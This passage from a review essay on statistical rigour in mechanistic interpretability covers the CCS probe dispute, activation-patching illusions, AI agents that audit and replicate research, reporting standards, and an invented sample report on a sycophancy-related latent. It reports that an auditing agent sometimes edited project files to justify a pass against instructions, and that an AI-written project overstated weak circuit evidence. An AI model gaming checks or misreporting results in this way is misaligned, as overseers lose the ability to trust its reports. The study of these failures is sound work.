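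The original results already suggested that the loss contributed little. When Burns and colleagues ignored it and used the direction along which the paired activations differed most, accuracy was 70.1%, only 1.1 points lower than with the loss. The dispute was therefore about what CCS measures. Burns and colleagues wanted it to measure what the model knows, but it seems to find whatever differs most prominently between the two texts. On ordinary film reviews these can be the same thing, which is why both teams could get high accuracy there.

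Later work has mostly built on the objection. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge, and changes how the method normalises the activations. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found that all the newer methods it tested, including some that train on easy labelled examples, lost accuracy when the data contained a prominent distractor. In a test on online comments, even when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, nearly every method's labels matched toxicity about as well or better.

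### Waking a dormant pathway

The second dispute concerns patching, or copying activations from one run into another. Copying a whole component is a coarse test, so researchers also patch a single direction **v**. If **a** is the activation in the current run and **a**′ the one in the source run, the patched activation is

**a** + (**v**·**a**′ − **v**·**a**) **v**

where **v** has length 1. If the output changes as though a feature had changed, it is tempting to conclude that **v** represents that feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this conclusion can fail, using a network with three hidden units:

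**h** = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

Suppose the current input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching h₂ alone replaces 0 with 0, so the output again stays at 1. But patching the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if h₃ had been patched. This happens because the difference in h₁ pushes h₂ to a value that it never takes on a natural input.

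Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They looked for the signal that encodes whether the correct name came first or second in the sentence. They used gradient descent to search two places for the direction with the largest effect. One was the MLP in layer 8, a block of neurons that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the average preference is gone.

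| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot reach the output. Replacing the entire activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, removing the disconnected part made little difference. (No direction there is disconnected from everything, so they removed the part that the three attention heads most responsible for the task do not read.)

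Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components passing a signal through the residual stream. The signal reaches the MLP's neurons whether or not the MLP uses it, and at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions in this MLP are disconnected from its output.

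### Is the effect an illusion?

According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. On that account, the two sides can agree that the patch changes the output, but they differ on whether a direction must carry the signal in normal operation before a researcher can call it a representation of the feature.

This is hard to settle because the toy network computes the same function whichever directions are used to describe its hidden layer. The layer can also be described using the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). The first carries the input to the output, the second is disconnected (it varies but has no effect), and the third is dormant (it is always 0). In this description, the supposedly illusory direction is the faithful one, and h₃ is a mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions.

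Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network, but reply that in a real model, the equivalent change of description would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. They therefore assume that components are the right units for an explanation, and support this with evidence that attention heads and MLPs tend to do different jobs.

They also consider that the MLP may contain two real signals that cancel out, so that patching one breaks the balance. They find this less likely, since the effect appears even with random weights and the signals would have to cancel exactly in many layers. But they cannot rule it out for a particular MLP, and researchers have found some whole components that oppose each other.

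*Whose Effect Is It?* agrees with Makelov and colleagues on the main point, that the network does not produce the effect itself, because patching the whole state leaves the dormant part unchanged. It adds that the patch need not be unusually large. In the toy example, patching the misleading direction moves the hidden state by 2.8, compared with 5.7 for replacing the whole state, so a check on the size of the change would not catch it. A larger effect than whole-state patching also does not prove that a direction is illusory, because the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect too, 140.7% against 123.6%.

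This dispute was about which baseline to use. Patching the MLP direction has a large effect compared with no patch, but comparisons with patching the entire MLP or with an MLP of random weights give no evidence that this MLP learned to carry the signal.

The appropriate baseline depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to control a model can use a dormant pathway, as long as it works reliably. Makelov and colleagues found that a popular method for editing a fact in a model's weights is roughly equivalent to intervening on one direction in an MLP. This helps explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. A successful edit does not show where the model stored the fact.

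### Two explanations of group multiplication

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cite the third dispute to support their proposal for continuous public review. It began with two peer-reviewed papers, *A Toy Model of Universality* by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* by Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024). Both studied networks that learn a group operation, a rule for combining two elements of a set into a third. An example is carrying out one rearrangement of objects after another.

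According to Lan and colleagues, the two papers reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) then unified the two explanations in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. Both explanations were partly correct, but the papers' experimental methods had made their results impossible to compare.

Three objects have six rearrangements, of which three take an even number of swaps and three take an odd number. These two sets are cosets, the equal blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. Suppose a neuron tracks whether the combination of two rearrangements is even or odd. One team could say that the neuron identifies the coset of the combination. Another could assign +1 to even rearrangements and −1 to odd ones, and say that the neuron multiplies the numbers for the two being combined. Both descriptions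 predict the same activations. If each team tested only for the quantities in its own description, the teams might appear to disagree even though both had described the neuron correctly.

The real disagreement was presumably more complicated, and Lan and colleagues attribute it only in general terms to experimental methodology. The method mattered more here than in the other two disputes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a circuit or a pattern across many neurons, as a hypothesis. Here that would have meant running both teams' tests on the same trained networks.

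### Would a correction have settled any of them?

The CCS accuracies were far too high to be luck. A probe that scored 71.2% on 400 test questions would be about 8.5 standard errors above chance. Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets with about nine prompts each, and used the more accurate of the two ways to label the probe's answers. Even after a Bonferroni correction for all 1,080 combinations, the p-value would be below one in a trillion, but the probes that found "Banana" would pass the same test just as easily.

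A separate claim, that CCS outperforms asking the model directly, is statistically uncertain. The average gain of 4 points comes from five models, with differences ranging from −2.2 to +12.7 points, and one model accounts for more than half of the total. Treating the five as a sample of language models, a paired t-test gives p ≈ 0.18. But even a clear gain in a larger sample would not have answered the objection from Farquhar and colleagues, because a method can outperform direct questions on these datasets and still follow Alice's opinion elsewhere.

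For the patching result, scoring the learned direction on new sentences already accounted for the search over thousands of dimensions. Correcting for the number of layers would not have helped, because Makelov and colleagues expect the same effect in many layers. The MLP with random weights was more informative because it served as a computational null, and the learned direction did no better than that null.

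A researcher can often test a network that multiplies group elements on every possible input. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so a network that combines two rearrangements has 14,400 possible inputs, and testing them all leaves no sampling error in measuring that network's behavior. Networks trained from different random starts may still learn different mechanisms by chance. Estimating how common each mechanism is would require a large sample of trained networks, and a stricter significance threshold could not replace that sample.

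## Rerunning published findings and reporting new ones

Those three disputes were about interpretation. Published numbers can also be wrong, and peer reviewers often lack the time to check them by running an author's code.

### An agent that runs the code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent built to check and repeat interpretability research. The agent, based on Claude Code, reads a project's plan, code, data and write-up, runs the code, and marks each item on a checklist as a pass or a fail. The items include whether the conclusions match the recorded results and whether the researchers report any measure of uncertainty. A fresh copy of the agent then repeats the experiment without seeing the write-up, and another compares the two sets of results. A repeated result passes if it is within 5% of the original.

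The agent was tested on 30 projects. AI agents wrote 20 of these, ten attempts to replicate well-known findings and ten open-ended investigations. Only ten were repositories by human researchers, so the audit's totals describe AI-written research more than the published literature.

Three of the paper's authors assessed the projects with the same checklist. Each project had one assessor and took 2.2 hours on average. They found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these, missed the other 20, and reported 51 that the humans had not.

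The humans and the agent probably both missed some failures. The humans caught 67 of the agent's 118 failures, or 57%. If they caught the same share of all failures, the total would be about 153, and both would have missed about 15. The number missed could be higher, because a failure that is easy for the agent to spot is probably easy for a human too. It could also be lower, because some of the 51 failures that only the agent found may not be real.

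The item on redundant code is one reason to doubt some of them. The agent often failed projects for copying a block of code instead of writing a reusable function, which the humans usually let pass and which doesn't make a finding false. The agent and the humans agreed on that item in only 30 to 40% of projects, so it may account for many of the 51. The paper also probably mislabels some averages in an appendix. They are described as issues found only by the agent, but they add up to about 137, close to the 138 found by the agent or the humans.

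The clearest case for running the code is an AI-written project on how a model completes three-letter acronyms. The write-up gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit. When Bai and colleagues' agent repeated the experiment, it got 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three of its evaluations. The repeat used the full dataset, but the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the write-up did not mention and the human assessor did not notice.

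The new value is better than the old one, so the shortcut had not inflated the result. If the metric is an ordinary correlation across examples, its standard error with 20 examples is about 0.13, and a change of 0.06 is well within chance. The real failure was using 20 examples without disclosing it. A fixed 5% tolerance exposed this failure, but it would also reject many honest small experiments and pass some large ones whose results had changed by more than chance would explain.

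In a second AI-written project, the research agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit, even though the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's original performance. Among the human-written repositories, one lacked the code for two reported analyses, and another contained a notebook file that would not open. A human caught an error that the agent missed. The write-up presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as the result for the whole study, but the score came from a single translation task.

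More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item. This count is strict, because redundant code is enough to fail and a project failed an item if any of the agent's three evaluations failed it. For claimed detections, the more important result is that all 20 AI-written projects and four of the ten human-written ones failed the item that requires error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests for the main results.

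The agent's agreement with the humans was above 80% when it ran the code and about 45% on average when it could only read. It also needed supervision, because in early trials it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, even though it had been told not to.

Its test of whether a finding generalises is also lenient, because the agent may try up to three new models or datasets and needs only one success. If a finding that does not generalise had a 20% chance of appearing to work on each try, it would pass 49% of the time.

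### Testing a claim without its code

Rerunning the same code doesn't test whether a different experiment would support the same claim. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave three AI systems only the claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers, without access to the paper or its code. The systems were Claude Code, AI Scientist (an earlier automated researcher) and the researchers' own system, also called Mechanist. Each had to design and run its own experiment. The researchers call this reproduction, but it is closer to replication.

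Three human experts and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the 48 attempts on the same rubric, which covered use of data, design, execution and analysis. The human experts gave Mechanist between 83% and 92% on the four parts, roughly 9 to 13 points above Claude Code and 31 to 38 above AI Scientist.

These scores measure how well each system did the work, not how many of the 16 claims held up. The rubric may also slightly favour confirmation, because only a system whose conclusion differs from the original paper's has to give a plausible explanation for the difference.

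The human panel and both language-model graders ranked Mechanist first overall, and their scores for individual attempts tended to rise and fall together. But the three systems differ so much that this kind of agreement is easy to get. Suppose two graders agreed only on the systems' averages, about 87, 76 and 53, and their scores within each system were unrelated, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their scores across all 48 attempts would still have a correlation of about 0.67. Correlations within each system would show whether the graders can tell a good replication from a bad one.

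The human experts and the language model agreed less on individual research topics. The experts ranked Mechanist first in all nine, but the language model ranked it first in only five. Wang and colleagues suggest that experts notice subtler errors. Chance could also explain much of the difference, because most topics have only one or two of the 16 papers.

In the failed attempts, AI Scientist often used up its budget dealing with missing software and unfamiliar file layouts before it reached the real experiment. In one steering experiment, Claude Code used a different method from the one required. Either kind of failure is weak evidence about the original claim, so an automated report that a finding "did not replicate" needs a record of what the system ran.

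### Proposed standards

Several recent papers propose rules for what authors should report. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has the most complete workflow:

1. Specify the target: the behaviour, the inputs, the questions the explanation should answer, the permitted kinds of explanation and the measure of error.
2. Report the residual risk, meaning the error that remains with the best explanation of the permitted kind.
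3. Check identifiability, and if several explanations fit equally well, report all of them.
4. Estimate the uncertainty, for example by resampling the data or varying the random seed.
5. Test the result against computational nulls.
6. State the scope of the claim, including whether it is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic.

The first two steps have a mathematical form. If q is a question about the network, such as how the output changes when a component is removed, the risk of an explanation e is

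L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer predicted by e)

where D measures the error. The residual risk is the lowest L that any permitted explanation achieves. For a circuit, the questions might be what happens when everything outside each candidate circuit is ablated, and D might be the difference between the outputs. Asking fewer questions cannot make an explanation unique. An explanation that answers every question perfectly still does so when some questions are dropped, and others may join it.

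The paper does not require authors to write out this notation, only to be able to state the choices if asked. An author can still choose a target that favours one explanation, but disclosure lets readers see, for instance, that the author considered only a short list of candidates.

Hu and colleagues focus more on the steps between finding a signal and identifying a mechanism. They want researchers to establish separately whether the network uses the information, what operation a component performs, how the components depend on one another, and which parts of the account hold in other conditions. The result of each step also depends on how the researcher measured it.

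In neuroscience experiments, suddenly silencing one brain region stops a zebra finch from singing, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to that region. The sudden effect came from disturbing other circuits, so it was poor evidence about what the region does. A single ablation in a language model can mislead in the same way. Comparing several interventions can reveal more. When researchers silenced one side of a mouse's motor planning area, activity there recovered quickly, but it did not recover when they silenced both sides. This suggested that either side could sustain the activity and restore it in the other.

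A report that a finding "also holds in a second model" needs similar care. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways components of two models can correspond. They can perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, occupy similar positions, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the models' weights or activations.

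Trott tested two of these with attention heads that attend to the previous token. For each head, he averaged the share of attention going from each token to the one before it. He did this at 16 points in the training of Pythia models of four sizes, with nine random seeds per size. Strong heads of this kind appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every model, but their positions varied more. A claim about timing would therefore generalise better than a claim about a particular layer.

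Trott also found that larger models developed these heads earlier and reached higher peaks. Some of this may be a look-elsewhere effect. He recorded the highest-scoring head in each model, and larger models have more heads, so their highest score would tend to be higher even if the heads were no different.

Mahale proposes a pass mark. The author lists the specifications that a competent analyst could defend, cites a source for each option, and publishes the code that turns each result into a claim. If the most common claim comes from n of the N specifications, it can stand at tolerance α when

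n/N ≥ 1 − α.

Mahale's claims about the GPT-2 circuit failed to meet the 80% standard, which corresponds to an α of 0.2. The most common claim had a 41.1% share, which would fall to 19.6% if the count included specifications that produced no circuit.

An author could pass this test by padding the list of metrics. If one metric supports a claim and another does not, the share is 50%, but adding three close variants of the favourable metric raises it to 80%. A claim can also pass because it is uninformative. The large random circuits in Mahale's study would pass this way, with a share of 100%. The share is more useful when reported next to the share for a null.

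In an ACL 2026 paper, Lan and colleagues propose a platform for continuous reviewing after publication, where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper. One of their examples is a forum comment about the indirect object circuit in GPT-2. A researcher had retested the circuit with another method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Readers of the original paper would have had to find that comment themselves.

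The platform would also host guidelines that users could revise, and it would record which claims depend on which experiments. If an assumption turned out to be false, the platform would warn people following the claims that depended on it. Lan and colleagues hope that public records of reviewing will give researchers a reason to take part, but acknowledge that they have not yet recruited users.

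| Proposal | Main requirement | Error it could catch | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Nulls, uncertainty, rival explanations and scope | A result that a random network can match | A real signal with the wrong label |
| Hu and colleagues | Separate evidence for each step from signal to mechanism | A probe result presented as a mechanism | A chance result at any one step |
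| Trott | The respect in which two models correspond | A claim of "the same circuit" based only on similar behaviour | An artefact of the method that appears in every model |
| Mahale | A minimum share of agreeing specifications | A result that depends on one setting | A vague claim, or a padded list |
| Lan and colleagues | A permanent public record of later checks | A finding that later work has undermined | Anything that nobody volunteers to check |

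The proposals are mostly compatible but differ on pass marks. Hu and colleagues do not want their principles to become a fixed checklist, and Lan and colleagues want guides instead of tests of correctness. Bai and colleagues used pass-or-fail items and found them brittle when the evidence was mixed. A regulator who must accept or reject a filing needs a threshold like Mahale's, but the share itself is more useful to readers of a research paper.

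### Objections

Some researchers fear that standards will discourage exploration. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should cover only the minimum and leave room for unusual methods. The *Dead Salmons* workflow exempts work intended to generate hypotheses. This exemption is sensible, but it protects readers only if authors keep calling the result exploratory. The next paper can easily introduce a latent found by browsing as "the deception latent". Checking also takes little work for many methods, since 20 null runs are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

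Another view is that interpretability needs better methods more than it needs statistics. *Dead Salmons* replies that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. The objection is still partly right, since improving the truth probes that tracked compliance with instructions took better training data. But von Klinski and colleagues needed controlled comparisons to find that problem and show that the new probe was better.

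A more practical objection is that an explanation is good enough if it helps someone control a model. Wang and colleagues give an example using Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences. Mechanist steered it with a latent linked to the alpha helix, a common structure in proteins. Across 900 sequences, the predicted helix content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while steering with a random latent gave 43.2%. The comparison with a random latent makes this result persuasive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a test of usefulness without a null or an estimate of uncertainty can mislead just as a probe can.

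The same experiment shows why "useful" needs a definition. Stronger steering raised the predicted helix content further, but fewer sequences contained a valid stretch of protein-coding DNA. Someone who measured only helix content would have chosen a setting that damaged the output. Lan and colleagues make the same argument about steering in general, and add that a benchmark may not represent the situations where people later use the model.

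Outsiders cannot rerun experiments on closed models, and this is the hardest objection to answer. They can repeat the work on open models, as other teams did after Lindsey's experiments on Claude, but the results neither confirm nor refute a claim about Claude. Sharing recorded activations, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for research in general, would help with part of the problem. For 500 statements at one layer of a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, one set of activations per statement takes up less than 5 megabytes. With the activations and labels, an outsider could repeat a permutation test, try other probes and look for confounds.

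Outsiders cannot test new prompts or interventions using only recorded activations. They would need the developer to run their code or give them access to the model. Until then, a causal claim about a closed model depends on the developer's own experiments, and the report should make this clear.

### A model report

The six steps of the *Dead Salmons* workflow do not include the number of places searched, so a report on a claimed detection should add it. The models, data and results in the example below are all **invented**. The researchers ask whether a latent in Model A shows, before the answer begins, that the model is about to accept a user's wrong suggestion on a question it otherwise answers correctly. They use 400 questions for the search and another 800 for testing. Model A accepts the wrong suggestion on half of the questions in each set.

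| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Places searched | 4 layers × 3 token positions × 16,384 latents = 196,608 |
| Family of tests | All 196,608, including two layers where a pilot study found nothing |
| Local p-value | 0.00000012 for the best latent, which is 5.3 standard errors from zero |
| Global p-value | 0.006; the maximum was at least as high in 11 of 1,999 shuffles |
| Null | The same search on a checkpoint from before chat training, with the same texts and labels: test AUROC 0.52 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.56) |
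| Held-out result | AUROC 0.61 (0.57 to 0.65), compared with 0.65 in the search data |
| Intervention | Ablating the latent lowers the rate of giving in from 50% to 44%; the largest drop from any of 50 similarly active latents is 4 points |
| Specifications agreeing | 31 of 48 (65%), from 4 layers, 3 positions, 2 dictionary sizes and 2 ablation methods |
| Second model | Model B, same procedure: AUROC 0.58 (0.54 to 0.62); ablation lowers the rate by 1 point (−2 to 4) |
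| Wording of the claim | "In Model A, one latent is weakly associated with accepting a wrong suggestion, and removing it makes this slightly less common. We found the association in Model B but did not confirm the causal effect. The latent may track uncertainty about the answer." |

A Bonferroni correction would give a global p-value of 0.023 instead of 0.006. Either way, the detection is unlikely to be due to chance, but the latent would be a poor indicator of when the model gives in. If its scores are roughly normal, a threshold with a 5% false-positive rate would catch only about 11% of those cases.

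The researchers fixed the criteria for agreement in advance: a test AUROC above 0.55 and a drop of at least 3 points after ablation. Only two of the 12 specifications at the earliest layer met both. Excluding that layer would raise the overall share from 65% (31 of 48) to 81% (29 of 36), just enough to pass Mahale's loosest threshold. The researchers could probably find a plausible reason to exclude it, but they would be choosing to do so after seeing the results, so the report keeps the 65% figure.

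The wording also avoids calling this a "sycophancy latent" or claiming that Model A knows it is misleading the user. Models may give in more often on questions they find difficult, so a latent that tracks difficulty could produce every number in the table. To separate sycophancy from difficulty, the researchers could compare questions that Model A answers with equal confidence when nobody suggests an answer.
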